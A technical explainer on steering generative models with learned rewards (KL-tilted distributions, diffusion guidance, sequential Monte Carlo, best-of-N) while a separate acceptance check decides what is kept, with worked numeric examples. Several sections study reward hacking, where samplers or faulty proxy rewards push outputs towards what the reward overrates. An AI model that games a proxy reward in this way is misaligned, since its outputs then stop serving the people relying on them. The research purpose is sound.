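# Steering generation with a reward model while a separate check decides what is accepted

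## What does it mean for a reward to steer an output but not to accept it?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, computer code or protein sequences after training on many existing examples. Each run draws one output at random, and some outputs are far likelier than others. Developers usually want good outputs to come up more often than they would without intervention. To do this, they commonly use a reward, which is a number that rates an output. Steering means using a reward to change which outputs are likely. Whether to accept an output for a user, a product or a database is a separate decision, and a system can base it on something other than the reward.

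Such a system has three parts. The *base model* is the pretrained generator before any reward is applied, and p(x) is the probability it gives to output x. The *reward model* is a learned function r(x) that scores an output, and steering makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *acceptance check* is the rule, program or person that accepts or rejects the finished output. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* by Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), for instance, a language model writes candidate answers, a reward model ranks them, and an answer is accepted only if it passes a verifier, such as a set of hidden tests for a program. The reward model takes few resources to run, and the verifier takes more.

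*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a working harness for research mathematics that separates steering from acceptance. AI workers write arguments and a separate verifier reviews them. A third agent, the curator, can score each line of enquiry from 0 to 1 for how promising it looks, and the workers consult the resulting ranking when they choose their next step. The curator does not have permission to submit or revoke facts, so even a score of 1 does not cause a fact to be accepted. The match is imperfect because the score is an agent's judgement rather than the output of a trained reward model. The verifier is also a model, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish its verdicts from validation by experts.

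### Where the scores come from

Relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Most reward models for language therefore start from comparisons. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians first used to rate players from the results of games. It assumes that every output i has a hidden score r_i, and that a judge who sees outputs i and j prefers i with probability

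P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to fit a reward model. Developers add a small layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into a single number, r. They run the model on a prompt with the answer the judge chose and again with the answer the judge rejected, then compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Most developers make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

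Scores from this procedure have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best steered distribution unchanged. An output that scores 2 would probably be preferred to one that scores 1, but the scores don't show whether either is fit for use, so a pass mark has to come from other evidence.

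Sometimes a measurement can replace the opinion. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can label each solution correct (1) or incorrect (0) and train a model to predict the probability that a solution is correct. Lambert calls this an outcome reward model. If the measurements are graded, the training is ordinary regression. For example, a laboratory assay gives a number for each of several hundred protein variants, and a model learns to predict that number from the sequence. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) steers protein generators with such assay data and focuses on sets of only about a hundred to a thousand labelled sequences, a range that few earlier studies had tried. A *measured reward* is a score that comes from measurements or from a model fitted to them.

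The score is a stand-in for quality, whether or not it is measured. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the *proxy reward*, the signal a system computes and optimises, from the *true reward*, the quality that signal is meant to represent. They attribute the gap to a shortage of good human labels and the difficulty of expressing aims such as helpfulness or safety as a number. Measurement narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For example, an outcome label depends only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number counts as correct.

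According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), real comparison data often violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry formula. The assumptions it lists are that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference in reward matters, and that comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them. Annotators also disagree, so a reward model has no fully agreed ground truth to match. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects figures from earlier experiments in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time.

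Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need not recover the true reward, only rank outputs in the same order, and that the Bradley–Terry fit does this. The correct order is enough for a method that keeps the top-scoring output of a batch, but not for methods that use the size of the score, as the standard theory of steering does.

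### The objective and its solution

Suppose a developer trains a generator to maximise expected reward and nothing else. The optimum is a generator that produces the single highest-scoring output every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a perfect reward and a perfect search would not prevent it, because the objective places no value on variety. The usual remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from the base model. The charge is the KL divergence,

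KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is zero when the new distribution q equals p, and grows as q puts weight on outputs that p made rare. The full objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p).

The number β sets the strength of the pull towards the base model, so a smaller β means stronger steering. (Khalaf and colleagues, like many others, write 1/λ where β stands here.)

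The solution takes a few lines. Let Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and define the *tilted distribution* as

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log( p*(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z. Substitute this for r(x) in the objective, and the terms in log p(x) cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖p*).

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is q = p*. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the same argument and states that it holds when β is positive, Z is positive and finite, and the expectations and divergences in the formula are finite. The proof also lets q be any distribution. In practice, q is limited to the distributions that a neural network of a given design can represent, which may not include p*.

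Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. It also notes that tilted distributions achieve the highest possible expected reward for any given divergence from the base model.

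### Where a reward can act

The formula defines a target but not how to reach it. No one can compute the target exactly for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even the next word from p* would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. All practical steering methods therefore approximate the target, and they can apply the reward at three places.

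A reward can steer the sampler without changing the base model's weights. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, and in guided denoising the reward shifts these steps towards higher scores. Best-of-N is a cruder method that draws N outputs, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert points out that best-of-N doesn't change the underlying model, so switching off the reward immediately restores the base model's behaviour.

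A reward can instead change the weights through an offline objective. Developers collect a fixed set of outputs with comparisons or scores, then train the model to favour the better ones without drawing new samples. Direct Preference Optimization, from Rafailov and colleagues, is one such method. It rearranges the tilted distribution's formula to express the reward in terms of the generator, so it can fit the generator directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

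The third route, direct policy training, is ordinary reinforcement learning. The model being trained generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights to raise the score. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The same data can serve more than one route. For example, the protein study compares guiding diffusion models with fine-tuning protein language models, using assay results for both.

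Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the target from the method, because it distinguishes two kinds of failure. A developer may have specified the wrong target, or may have approximated the right one badly. Better sampling or longer training helps only with a bad approximation.

### Four outputs and one that nobody wants

A small example shows the effect and limits of tilting. A base model can produce four outputs, with the probabilities and rewards below, and β = 1. The weight column is p(x) · exp(r(x)), and dividing each weight by the total, 3.43, gives the tilted distribution. The last column shows the result if output D is unacceptable and a check removes it.

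| Output | Base probability | Reward | Weight | Tilted | Tilted, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |

Average reward rises from 0.75 under the base model to 1.76 under the tilted one. The objective J(q), which is average reward minus divergence from the base model, rises from 0.75 to 1.23. A generator that always produced D would get the full reward of 3, but its divergence is also almost exactly 3, so its J(q) is close to zero.

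Steering has done harm in the case of D. The reward model wrongly rated D highest, and steering raised its share of runs from 5% to 29%. Stronger steering makes this worse, with the share reaching 65% at β = 0.5. Best-of-N also favours D, returning it in about 34% of cases with N = 8. The size of the error matters too, which limits Sun and Shen's defence. If the reward model gave D a score of 6 instead of 3, the ranking of the four outputs would be the same, but D would take 89% of the tilted distribution.

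A reward that correctly scored D low would make D rarer but would not eliminate it. Tilting multiplies the odds between any two outputs by exp(reward gap/β), which is never zero. If D scores −5, it still appears about once in 7,200 draws. Training the weights also leaves D possible. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that standard fine-tuning never brings the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) to exactly zero, so every text that was possible before training remains possible after it. They draw this conclusion for both reinforcement learning and Direct Preference Optimization.

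Assigning D a reward of minus infinity is itself an acceptance check, because it requires first deciding that D is unacceptable. The result is exactly the last column of the table, since exp(−∞) is zero. But a reward model fitted to comparisons cannot supply this check, because its outputs are finite numbers with no zero point.

Excluding outputs requires a separate rule, b(x), which equals 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. The tilted distribution restricted to accepted outputs is then proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · b(x). Kim and colleagues show that restricting any starting distribution this way gives the closest distribution in KL divergence that always obeys the rule. The accepted outputs also keep their relative proportions, so C is about 1.4 times as likely as B both before and after D is excluded. The simplest way to sample from the restricted distribution is to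 draw from the tilted one, discard whatever fails the check, and draw again. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the average number of draws per accepted output as one over the acceptance rate. Here that is 1.41, against 1.05 for the unsteered base model, because a reward that disagrees with the check increases the number of draws needed.

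With the check alone, the accepted outputs would average a reward of 0.63. Steering with the reward raises that average to 1.25, though the check still decides which outputs are accepted.

The zero in the table holds only if the check always recognises D. If the check misses D one time in ten, D makes up 0.5% of accepted outputs without steering and 4% with steering, because steering makes far more of the outputs that reach the check D. A check that is good enough for the base model may therefore be inadequate once the model is steered.

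### Admitting and writing

"Accepting" an output can mean *admitting* it, which is approving it for use, or *writing* it, which is storing it where later runs will read it. A cook who tastes a soup and sends it to the table has admitted it. If the cook copies the recipe into the kitchen's recipe book, the cook has written it, and everyone who later cooks from the book will repeat any mistake in it.

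Software can decide separately what may guide the work and what to accept. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, receives reports that some piece of work has passed its tests. If the tool that sent a report cannot prove it, the system keeps the record and may display it, but a flag bars the record from promoting a memory or changing what the system learns. Ansatz makes a similar distinction between projects. A worker can look up a claim that the verifier accepted in an earlier investigation and take ideas from it, but cannot use it as a premise until someone has proved it again in the new project. If Ansatz later revokes a fact, it also removes every result with a declared dependence on it.

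## How does a reward guide a denoising model?

A denoising model builds its output in many small steps, so a reward can influence the output before it is finished. If each step gets exactly the right push towards higher reward, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution. Computing that push is usually impractical, and the common shortcuts can distort the outputs even when the reward is correct.

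### From noise to an output

To train a flow model, developers take finished examples, such as photographs, and mix each one with random noise. The mixture at time t is

X_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · output,

so X_0 is pure noise and X_1 is a finished output. A neural network receives X_t and learns to predict the difference between output and noise, averaged over all the pairs that could have produced that mixture. To generate something new, the sampler draws fresh noise, moves it a small way in the predicted direction, and repeats until t reaches 1. Diffusion models use a slightly different mixture but the same idea. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, describe two common ways to run them. DDIM follows a fixed path from the starting noise, while DDPM also adds a little fresh noise at each step.

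Both kinds of model rely on the *score*. If p_t(x) is the probability density of noisy states at time t, the score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which a small change to x raises its log-probability fastest. It is unrelated to the number a reward model gives. For a standard bell curve, the score at x is −x, so the push towards the centre is twice as strong at 2 as at 1. For the mixture above, the score is the average noise in x multiplied by −1/(1 − t). A network that predicts the noise in a state therefore also gives the score, and subtracting the predicted noise gives a prediction of the finished output. Early predictions average over many possible outputs, so predicted images look blurred.

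### The value of an unfinished output

A reward model rates finished outputs. A half-denoised image is still largely noise and resembles nothing in the reward model's training data. One such state can also lead to many different outputs, some good and some bad. The sampler needs a single number that summarises the rewards of everything the state might become. The right one is

h_t(x) = E[ exp(r(X_1)/β) | X_t = x ],

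the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the base model could finish from x. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, call it the Doob h-function.

The quantity h differs from the average reward. Suppose state A leads to a reward of 0 or 3 with equal chance, and state B always leads to a reward of 2. B has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But with β = 1, h is 10.5 for A and 7.4 for B, because the tilted distribution gives an output with reward 3 about 20 times its base weight.

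To see why h is the right quantity, suppose the sampler moves from state x to state y with the base model's probability multiplied by h(y)/h(x). These probabilities sum to 1 because h(x) is the average of h(y) one step later. Multiplying them along a whole path cancels the intermediate h values and leaves the base probability of the path times h_1(end)/h_0(start). At the end nothing is uncertain, so h_1 is exp(r(x)/β) for a finished output x. If the finished output is independent of the starting noise, h_0 is the same for every start. Finished outputs then appear in proportion to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which is the tilted distribution.

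In continuous time, weighting the states by h_t turns their density into p_t(x) · h_t(x), up to a constant. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the new score is

∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x).

Guidance supplies the second term. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the guided process ends in the tilted distribution if the starting noise and the finished output are independent. A "memoryless" noise schedule meets this condition by adding so much noise early on that the starting noise has no effect on the output. Its noise level is infinite at t = 0, so practical samplers use milder schedules. In the Gaussian cases that Dandapanthula and Boffi solve, milder schedules shift the output's average too little and leave its spread too large.

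Computing h is the larger difficulty, because an exact value requires averaging over every possible ending. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so probably no fast general method exists. Samplers instead estimate h by drawing k possible endpoints from the current state, computing exp(r/β) for each, and taking the mean. Each endpoint requires one or more extra runs of the network, so k is often small and sometimes one.

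### Overshooting with a correct reward

With one endpoint, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so log h becomes r/β. The sampler then moves toward higher average reward, which is the wrong target, as the example of states A and B showed. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the resulting process exactly for bell-curve distributions.

In this example, the base model outputs a single number drawn from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is −(x − a)², so the best output is a. We set β = 1. The table applies the formulas, and its last two columns use a = 3. J(q) is the objective that the tilted distribution maximises.

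| Sampler | Mean | Variance | Average reward | J(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| Exact guidance | 0.67a | 0.33 | −1.33 | −3.55 |
| One random endpoint | 1.08a | 0.14 | −0.19 | −5.97 |
| One fixed endpoint | 0.96a | 0.002 | −0.02 | −6.78 |

Exact guidance moves the average two-thirds of the way to the best point and keeps a third of the variance. The one-endpoint estimate moves the average past the best point and keeps less than half of the variance it should. Its average reward is better than exact guidance's, but its J(q) is worse because its outputs move too far from the base model. The last row shows a related method, flow map reward guidance, which uses the single endpoint that the unguided flow would reach from the current state. It never overshoots, but its outputs are almost identical.

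Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. The reward is correct here, since a is the best output, so the error comes entirely from the sampler. Stronger steering increases the error. At β = 0.5, the one-endpoint sampler has mean 1.28a and variance 0.02, while exact guidance gives mean 0.80a and variance 0.20.

The error also makes the acceptance check harder to test. With a = 3, about one in 44 draws from the base model exceeds the exact sampler's average, but only about one in 1,600 exceeds the one-endpoint sampler's average. If developers tested the check on 1,000 base outputs, they would expect fewer than one above the one-endpoint average, so they would learn little about how the check handles typical guided outputs.

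The excess push comes mostly from the early steps. In the bell-curve case, the one-endpoint push is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2v/β, where v is the variance of the finished output given the current state. In the example, v falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 halfway and 0.1 at three-quarters, so the factor falls from 3 to 2 to 1.2.

Drawing more endpoints improves the guidance only slowly. The estimate converges to exact guidance as the number of endpoints, k, goes to infinity, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k endpoints instead of one can shift the outputs by at most a constant times √(log k). This bound is less than twice as large for a thousand endpoints as for eight. For any fixed k, the error in the push also keeps growing in proportion to the distance from the best point.

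### Damping the reward

Since the excess has a known size, the sampler can divide it out. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. In the notation used here, it replaces β at each step with

β_t = β + 2v_t, where v_t = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the base model's outputs. In the example β_t starts at 3, falls to 2 halfway and ends at 1. The schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly for a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and it needs no extra endpoints. A larger constant β can't do the same. Setting β = 2.25 throughout would bring the one-endpoint average to 0.67a, but the variance would be 0.41 instead of 0.33.

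Images do not follow a bell curve, so the user has to tune σ for them. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the picture. Undamped guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder described in the prompt, while damped guidance kept him. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance left the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. With ImageReward, a model of human preferences, undamped guidance drew an archaeologist but left out the brush mentioned in the prompt. Damping matched or beat eight endpoints in these comparisons. A guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one endpoint and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

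These pictures are weaker evidence than the formulas. Each setting had only four images, the damping strength varied between prompts, and some comparisons used a smaller β for the damped sampler than for the undamped one. Blueness is also a poor measure of the quality of a fox picture, so the images reflect both the sampler's error and the reward's faults.

### Choosing between distant modes

Outputs often fall into separate clusters, called modes. Exact guidance can favour a distant mode because h includes every possible ending. When h is estimated from a few endpoints, guidance usually can't do this, because those endpoints tend to fall in the mode the current state is already heading for.

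Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case. The base model has two equal, well-separated modes, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. A sample from the exact tilted distribution is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), which is 99.3% when R is five times β. But the estimated guidance has no effect, because the gradient of a step-shaped reward is zero almost everywhere, so the output is positive only half the time, however many endpoints the sampler draws.

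Running the guided sampler n times and keeping the highest-reward output fixes this, because it fails only if all n runs end on the wrong side. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation with 1,000 groups of runs, the success rate was 0.502 for a single run, 0.931 for the best of four and 0.996 for the best of eight, close to the formula. But this probability depends on n, not on R. If R equals β, samples from the tilted distribution should be positive only 73% of the time, but the best of eight runs would still be positive 99.6% of the time.

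A smooth reward does provide a gradient, and in another simulation guidance then moved more outputs into the right mode. The problem remains on a two-dimensional checkerboard, where the base model spreads its outputs evenly over 18 squares and the reward peaks at one point. Exact tilting gave outputs with a total variance of 0.46. Estimated guidance gave a variance of 1.93 with one endpoint and 1.40 with eight, because many outputs stayed on distant squares. Estimated guidance can therefore leave too little variety within a mode and too much between modes.

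A test with FLUX suggests that selection can matter more than guidance. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clear. Undamped guidance lowered the average probability of a yes from 0.78 to 0.63, while damped guidance raised it to 0.83. Choosing the best of 16 images brought every method, including the unguided one, to between 0.90 and 0.91. The test used one prompt and only 20 images per method.

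### Guidance towards a class

Much of the theory of guidance concerns class labels. To generate pictures of dogs, the sampler adds γ · ∇ log p_t(dog | x) to the score, where p_t(dog | x) is the probability that the noisy state x came from a picture of a dog. Classifier guidance estimates this probability with a classifier trained on noisy states. Classifier-free guidance gets the same term by subtracting a score that ignores the label from one that uses it. The label probability is an h-function for a binary reward, which depends only on whether the picture has the label.

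The number γ sets the strength of the guidance. At γ = 1, the sampler draws from the dog pictures in their natural proportions. Practitioners often choose a larger γ to get outputs that match the label more strongly, but no general formula describes the distribution of outputs for these larger values. Cao and colleagues study the narrower question of whether the outputs stay near the *support* of the class, the region where its genuine examples lie. An output far from the support is likely to be malformed.

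Under certain assumptions, the distance to the target's support provably shrinks to zero as denoising nears its end. This holds for every starting point and every γ of 1 or more, both for DDIM and, with probability one, for DDPM. The proof rewrites each step as a sum of forces. The target class pulls the state towards a weighted average of its own examples. When γ exceeds 1, the other classes also push the state away from the weighted averages of their examples. Near the end, the pull is stronger than the push, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears.

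The assumptions are strict:

- Each class occupies a bounded, convex region with some interior, and no two regions overlap. Convex means that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it, which guarantees that the weighted average is inside too.
- The target class has a positive share of the data, and its density does not fall to zero anywhere in its region.
- The sampler knows the exact score and the exact label gradient.
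- The steps are fine enough. A larger γ may require finer steps, so strong guidance with coarse steps can still produce distorted outputs.

In two-dimensional simulations, outputs also stayed on target when the regions were not convex, but Cao and colleagues have no proof of this. The result also does not cover the usual kind of error in a learned score. A network learns the score on states that ordinary noising produces, but guidance takes the sampler to other states, so a small average error in training does not guarantee a small error along the guided path.

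The gap is wider for a learned reward, because estimates from a few endpoints do not give the exact gradient that the proof requires. Support robustness is also a modest guarantee, since it can rule out impossible outputs and still allow very unusual ones. In the bell-curve example, the support is the whole number line, so no output could leave it, yet the one-endpoint sampler still overshot. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier result for classes on separate intervals, in which strong guidance drives outputs to the edge of the target region.

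### Steering without a gradient

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as how well an image compresses or a rating from a remote service that returns only a number. The sampler can still use these rewards to choose between partly finished outputs.

*CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) applies the reward after each block of B denoising steps. In each block, the sampler runs N copies of the current state forward with the base model. It predicts a finished output from each copy, computes the reward of each prediction, and starts the next block from the copy with the highest reward. If one block covers the whole process, the method is ordinary best-of-N. With shorter blocks, the reward affects sampling earlier, when the predictions are less accurate. For the same N, shorter blocks require more reward computations but the same number of denoising steps.

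In a test on a three-cluster distribution with the reward peak far outside the clusters, CoDe gained more reward for a given divergence than the alternatives, and it needed far fewer copies than best-of-N. CoDe selects for average reward rather than h, so with accurate predictions it would keep state B in the earlier example. It can choose only among states the base model proposes, so N has to be large when good outputs are rare. Singh and colleagues reduce the N needed by starting from a partly noised reference image, such as a painting in the desired style, instead of pure noise.

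Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a whole population of partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. *Propose.* Move each of the K particles forward with the base model.
2. *Weight.* Give each particle a weight that reflects its predicted reward.
3. *Resample.* Draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising particles tend to get several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.

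The weights along a path must multiply to exp(r/β). One way to do this is to set the weight at each checkpoint to exp(change in predicted reward/β), counting the prediction before the first checkpoint as zero. The intermediate predictions then cancel in the product, leaving only the final reward. As the number of copies K grows, the population approaches the tilted distribution, whereas keeping the best copy at every block does not preserve the proportions of that distribution.

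Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the first checkpoint. With β = 1, their weights are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, so the best particle gets 2.6 of the four places on average. With β = 0.25, it has 98% of the weight, and the next population will probably be four copies of it. This concentration of weight, called *weight degeneracy*, is common when steering is strong, because the base model makes the proposals and the reward only reweights them afterwards.

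*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the proposals as well. Its method, TRI-TSMC, trains a small network to estimate how promising each state is, and multiplies the base model's step probabilities by that estimate. The ideal estimate is h, which would give every path the same remaining weight and make resampling unnecessary. In each round of training, the method runs the particles and weights their paths. It then reduces the differences between the weights so that a few lucky paths do not dominate, and adjusts the network to make the heavily weighted paths more likely.

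Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They used ImageReward to steer generation, then evaluated the images with two measures that played no part in the steering: HPS, another model of human preferences, and GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes.

| Method | Images per prompt | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
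| Base model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| FK-Steering (earlier particle method) | 8 | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 4, in each of 2 rounds | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

TRI-TSMC has the highest steering reward, but best-of-N does best on the other two measures and slightly outperforms FK-Steering on all three. The more elaborate methods have no clear advantage here except on the reward used for steering.

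### Guiding text

Diffusion language models apply denoising to text. A common type starts with a row of masked positions. At each step, the network gives every masked position a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The sampler then fills in a few positions, often those with the most concentrated distributions, and does not change them afterward.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies directly to text diffusion models, since it needs only a reward for a predicted text. Wang and colleagues tested it on a masked diffusion model with 15 prompts and 900 samples. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when another language model, here GPT-2, assigns the text higher probability. Perplexity fell from 104.4 for the base model to 44.1 with best-of-48, 36.7 with FK-Steering using 48 particles, and 29.8 with TRI-TSMC using 16 particles in each of three rounds. Both particle methods beat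 best-of-N here, whereas on images FK-Steering did slightly worse than best-of-N. GPT-2's perplexity was part of the steering reward, so the lower perplexity is not independent evidence of better writing. The texts also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs dropping from 0.92 for the base model to 0.83 with FK-Steering and 0.77 with TRI-TSMC. TRI-TSMC scored 0.73 for grammar against FK-Steering's 0.39, but only TRI-TSMC's reward included grammar.

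Gradient guidance is harder on text. A small change to a pixel gives another valid pixel, but there is nothing between one word and the next. The reward model is itself a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, describe two existing ways to obtain a gradient:

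- *Soft embeddings.* The sampler gives the reward model the average embedding of all candidate tokens, weighted by probability. The gradient is exact for that input, but the average may lie far from any real token, where the reward model has no training.
- *Sampled tokens.* The sampler draws a real token, computes the reward gradient there, and applies it as though the input had been the average. The reward is reliable, but the gradient belongs to a different point.

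Both errors grow as the network becomes less certain. The paper's method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs at each position. The weight on the sampled token is the entropy of the position's distribution (a measure of its uncertainty) divided by the largest possible entropy, log V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The soft embedding gets the remaining weight. The sampler then adjusts the token probabilities along the reward gradient one or more times before it fills any positions.

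In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a position with 90% probability on one token and 10% on another gives the sampled token a weight of 0.03. That is reasonable, because the average is already close to a real embedding. But a position split evenly between 100 tokens gives the sampled token a weight of only 0.43, so the reward model still receives a blend that matches no word. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that the mixture improves on sampled tokens at every level of uncertainty, assuming that the reward model's error is small near real tokens and grows steadily with distance from them.

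In experiments on language models with about 7 billion parameters, EntRGi outperformed APS, the leading method based on sampled tokens. Fine-tuning a model on its own guided outputs gave a reported 70% relative improvement over diffu-GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models.

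## How does a reward guide a language model as it writes?

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A system can use a reward to choose among finished texts or to change the odds of each token during writing. When good texts are rare, choosing among finished texts requires generating many of them, and changing the odds takes far less computation. But choosing among finished texts limits how far a faulty reward can shift the output. Changing the odds has no comparable limit, and it needs scores for unfinished text, which are hard to get right.

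### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-N draws N complete outputs independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random.

Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as under the base model. It can return x only if at least one of the N draws is x. Each draw is x with probability p(x), so the chance that at least one is x is at most N · p(x). The same argument applies to any set of outputs, such as all programs with a certain bug. The bound holds however wrong the reward is, because the argument doesn't depend on the reward.

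In the four-output example, the base model produces D 5% of the time, and the reward model wrongly gives D the top score. With N = 4, best-of-N returns D whenever D is among the four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. This is below the limit of 4 × 5% = 20%.

| Output | Base probability | Best of 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.347 | 1.16 |
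| C | 0.15 | 0.405 | 2.70 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.185 | 3.71 |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Raising D's score from 3 to 6 lifted its share of the tilted distribution to 89%, about 18 times its base rate, but best-of-4 would still return it 18.5% of the time. The bound also limits how often bad outputs get past the acceptance check. If bad outputs that the check misses make up one in 10,000 base outputs, they make up at most 16 in 10,000 with N = 16. The true reward can still fall as N grows, because more draws turn up more outputs that the reward model overrates.

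A second bound concerns the KL divergence from the base model, which is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive it, suppose first that ties never happen. Let u be the share of base-model outputs that score below x. For a random base output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. A draw of x wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws can be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the density of x by N · u^(N−1), and the divergence is

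∫ N u^(N−1) · log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N, with u running from 0 to 1.

Real texts sometimes tie because the same text can be drawn twice. The calculation holds again if each draw gets a random number to break ties. Dropping that number afterwards cannot raise the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound for texts.

The bound is 0.64 for N = 4, 2.50 for N = 32 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3. In the example, the actual divergence is 0.57 and the average reward is 1.71. The tilted distribution with β = 1 does slightly better on both, with a divergence of 0.53 and an average reward of 1.76.

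The factor-of-N bound also shows when best-of-N needs too many samples. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where a text is good only if it contains no c. A 32-letter text is good about once in 430,000 draws, so best-of-N would need at least 215,000 samples to produce a good text half the time. A sampler that discards each c as it appears needs to draw only about 48 letters.

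### Changing the odds of each token

Sampling from the tilted distribution one token at a time requires the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model could continue each unfinished text, or prefix. This average is the same h that guides a denoising model. For text, researchers usually call it a value function, V.

The sampler multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by V, the value of the prefix that the token would create, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If V is exact, the finished texts follow the tilted distribution. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, developers often weight texts by the reward itself. V is then the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix, will reach a correct answer.

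Suppose the four outputs are two-word texts, where A and D start with "red" and B and C start with "blue". The base model writes "red" first 55% of the time. With β = 1, V is 2.73 after "red" and 4.28 after "blue", so the steered sampler writes "red" first 44% of the time. After "red" it chooses D with probability 67%, so it produces D 29% of the time overall, which matches D's share of the tilted distribution.

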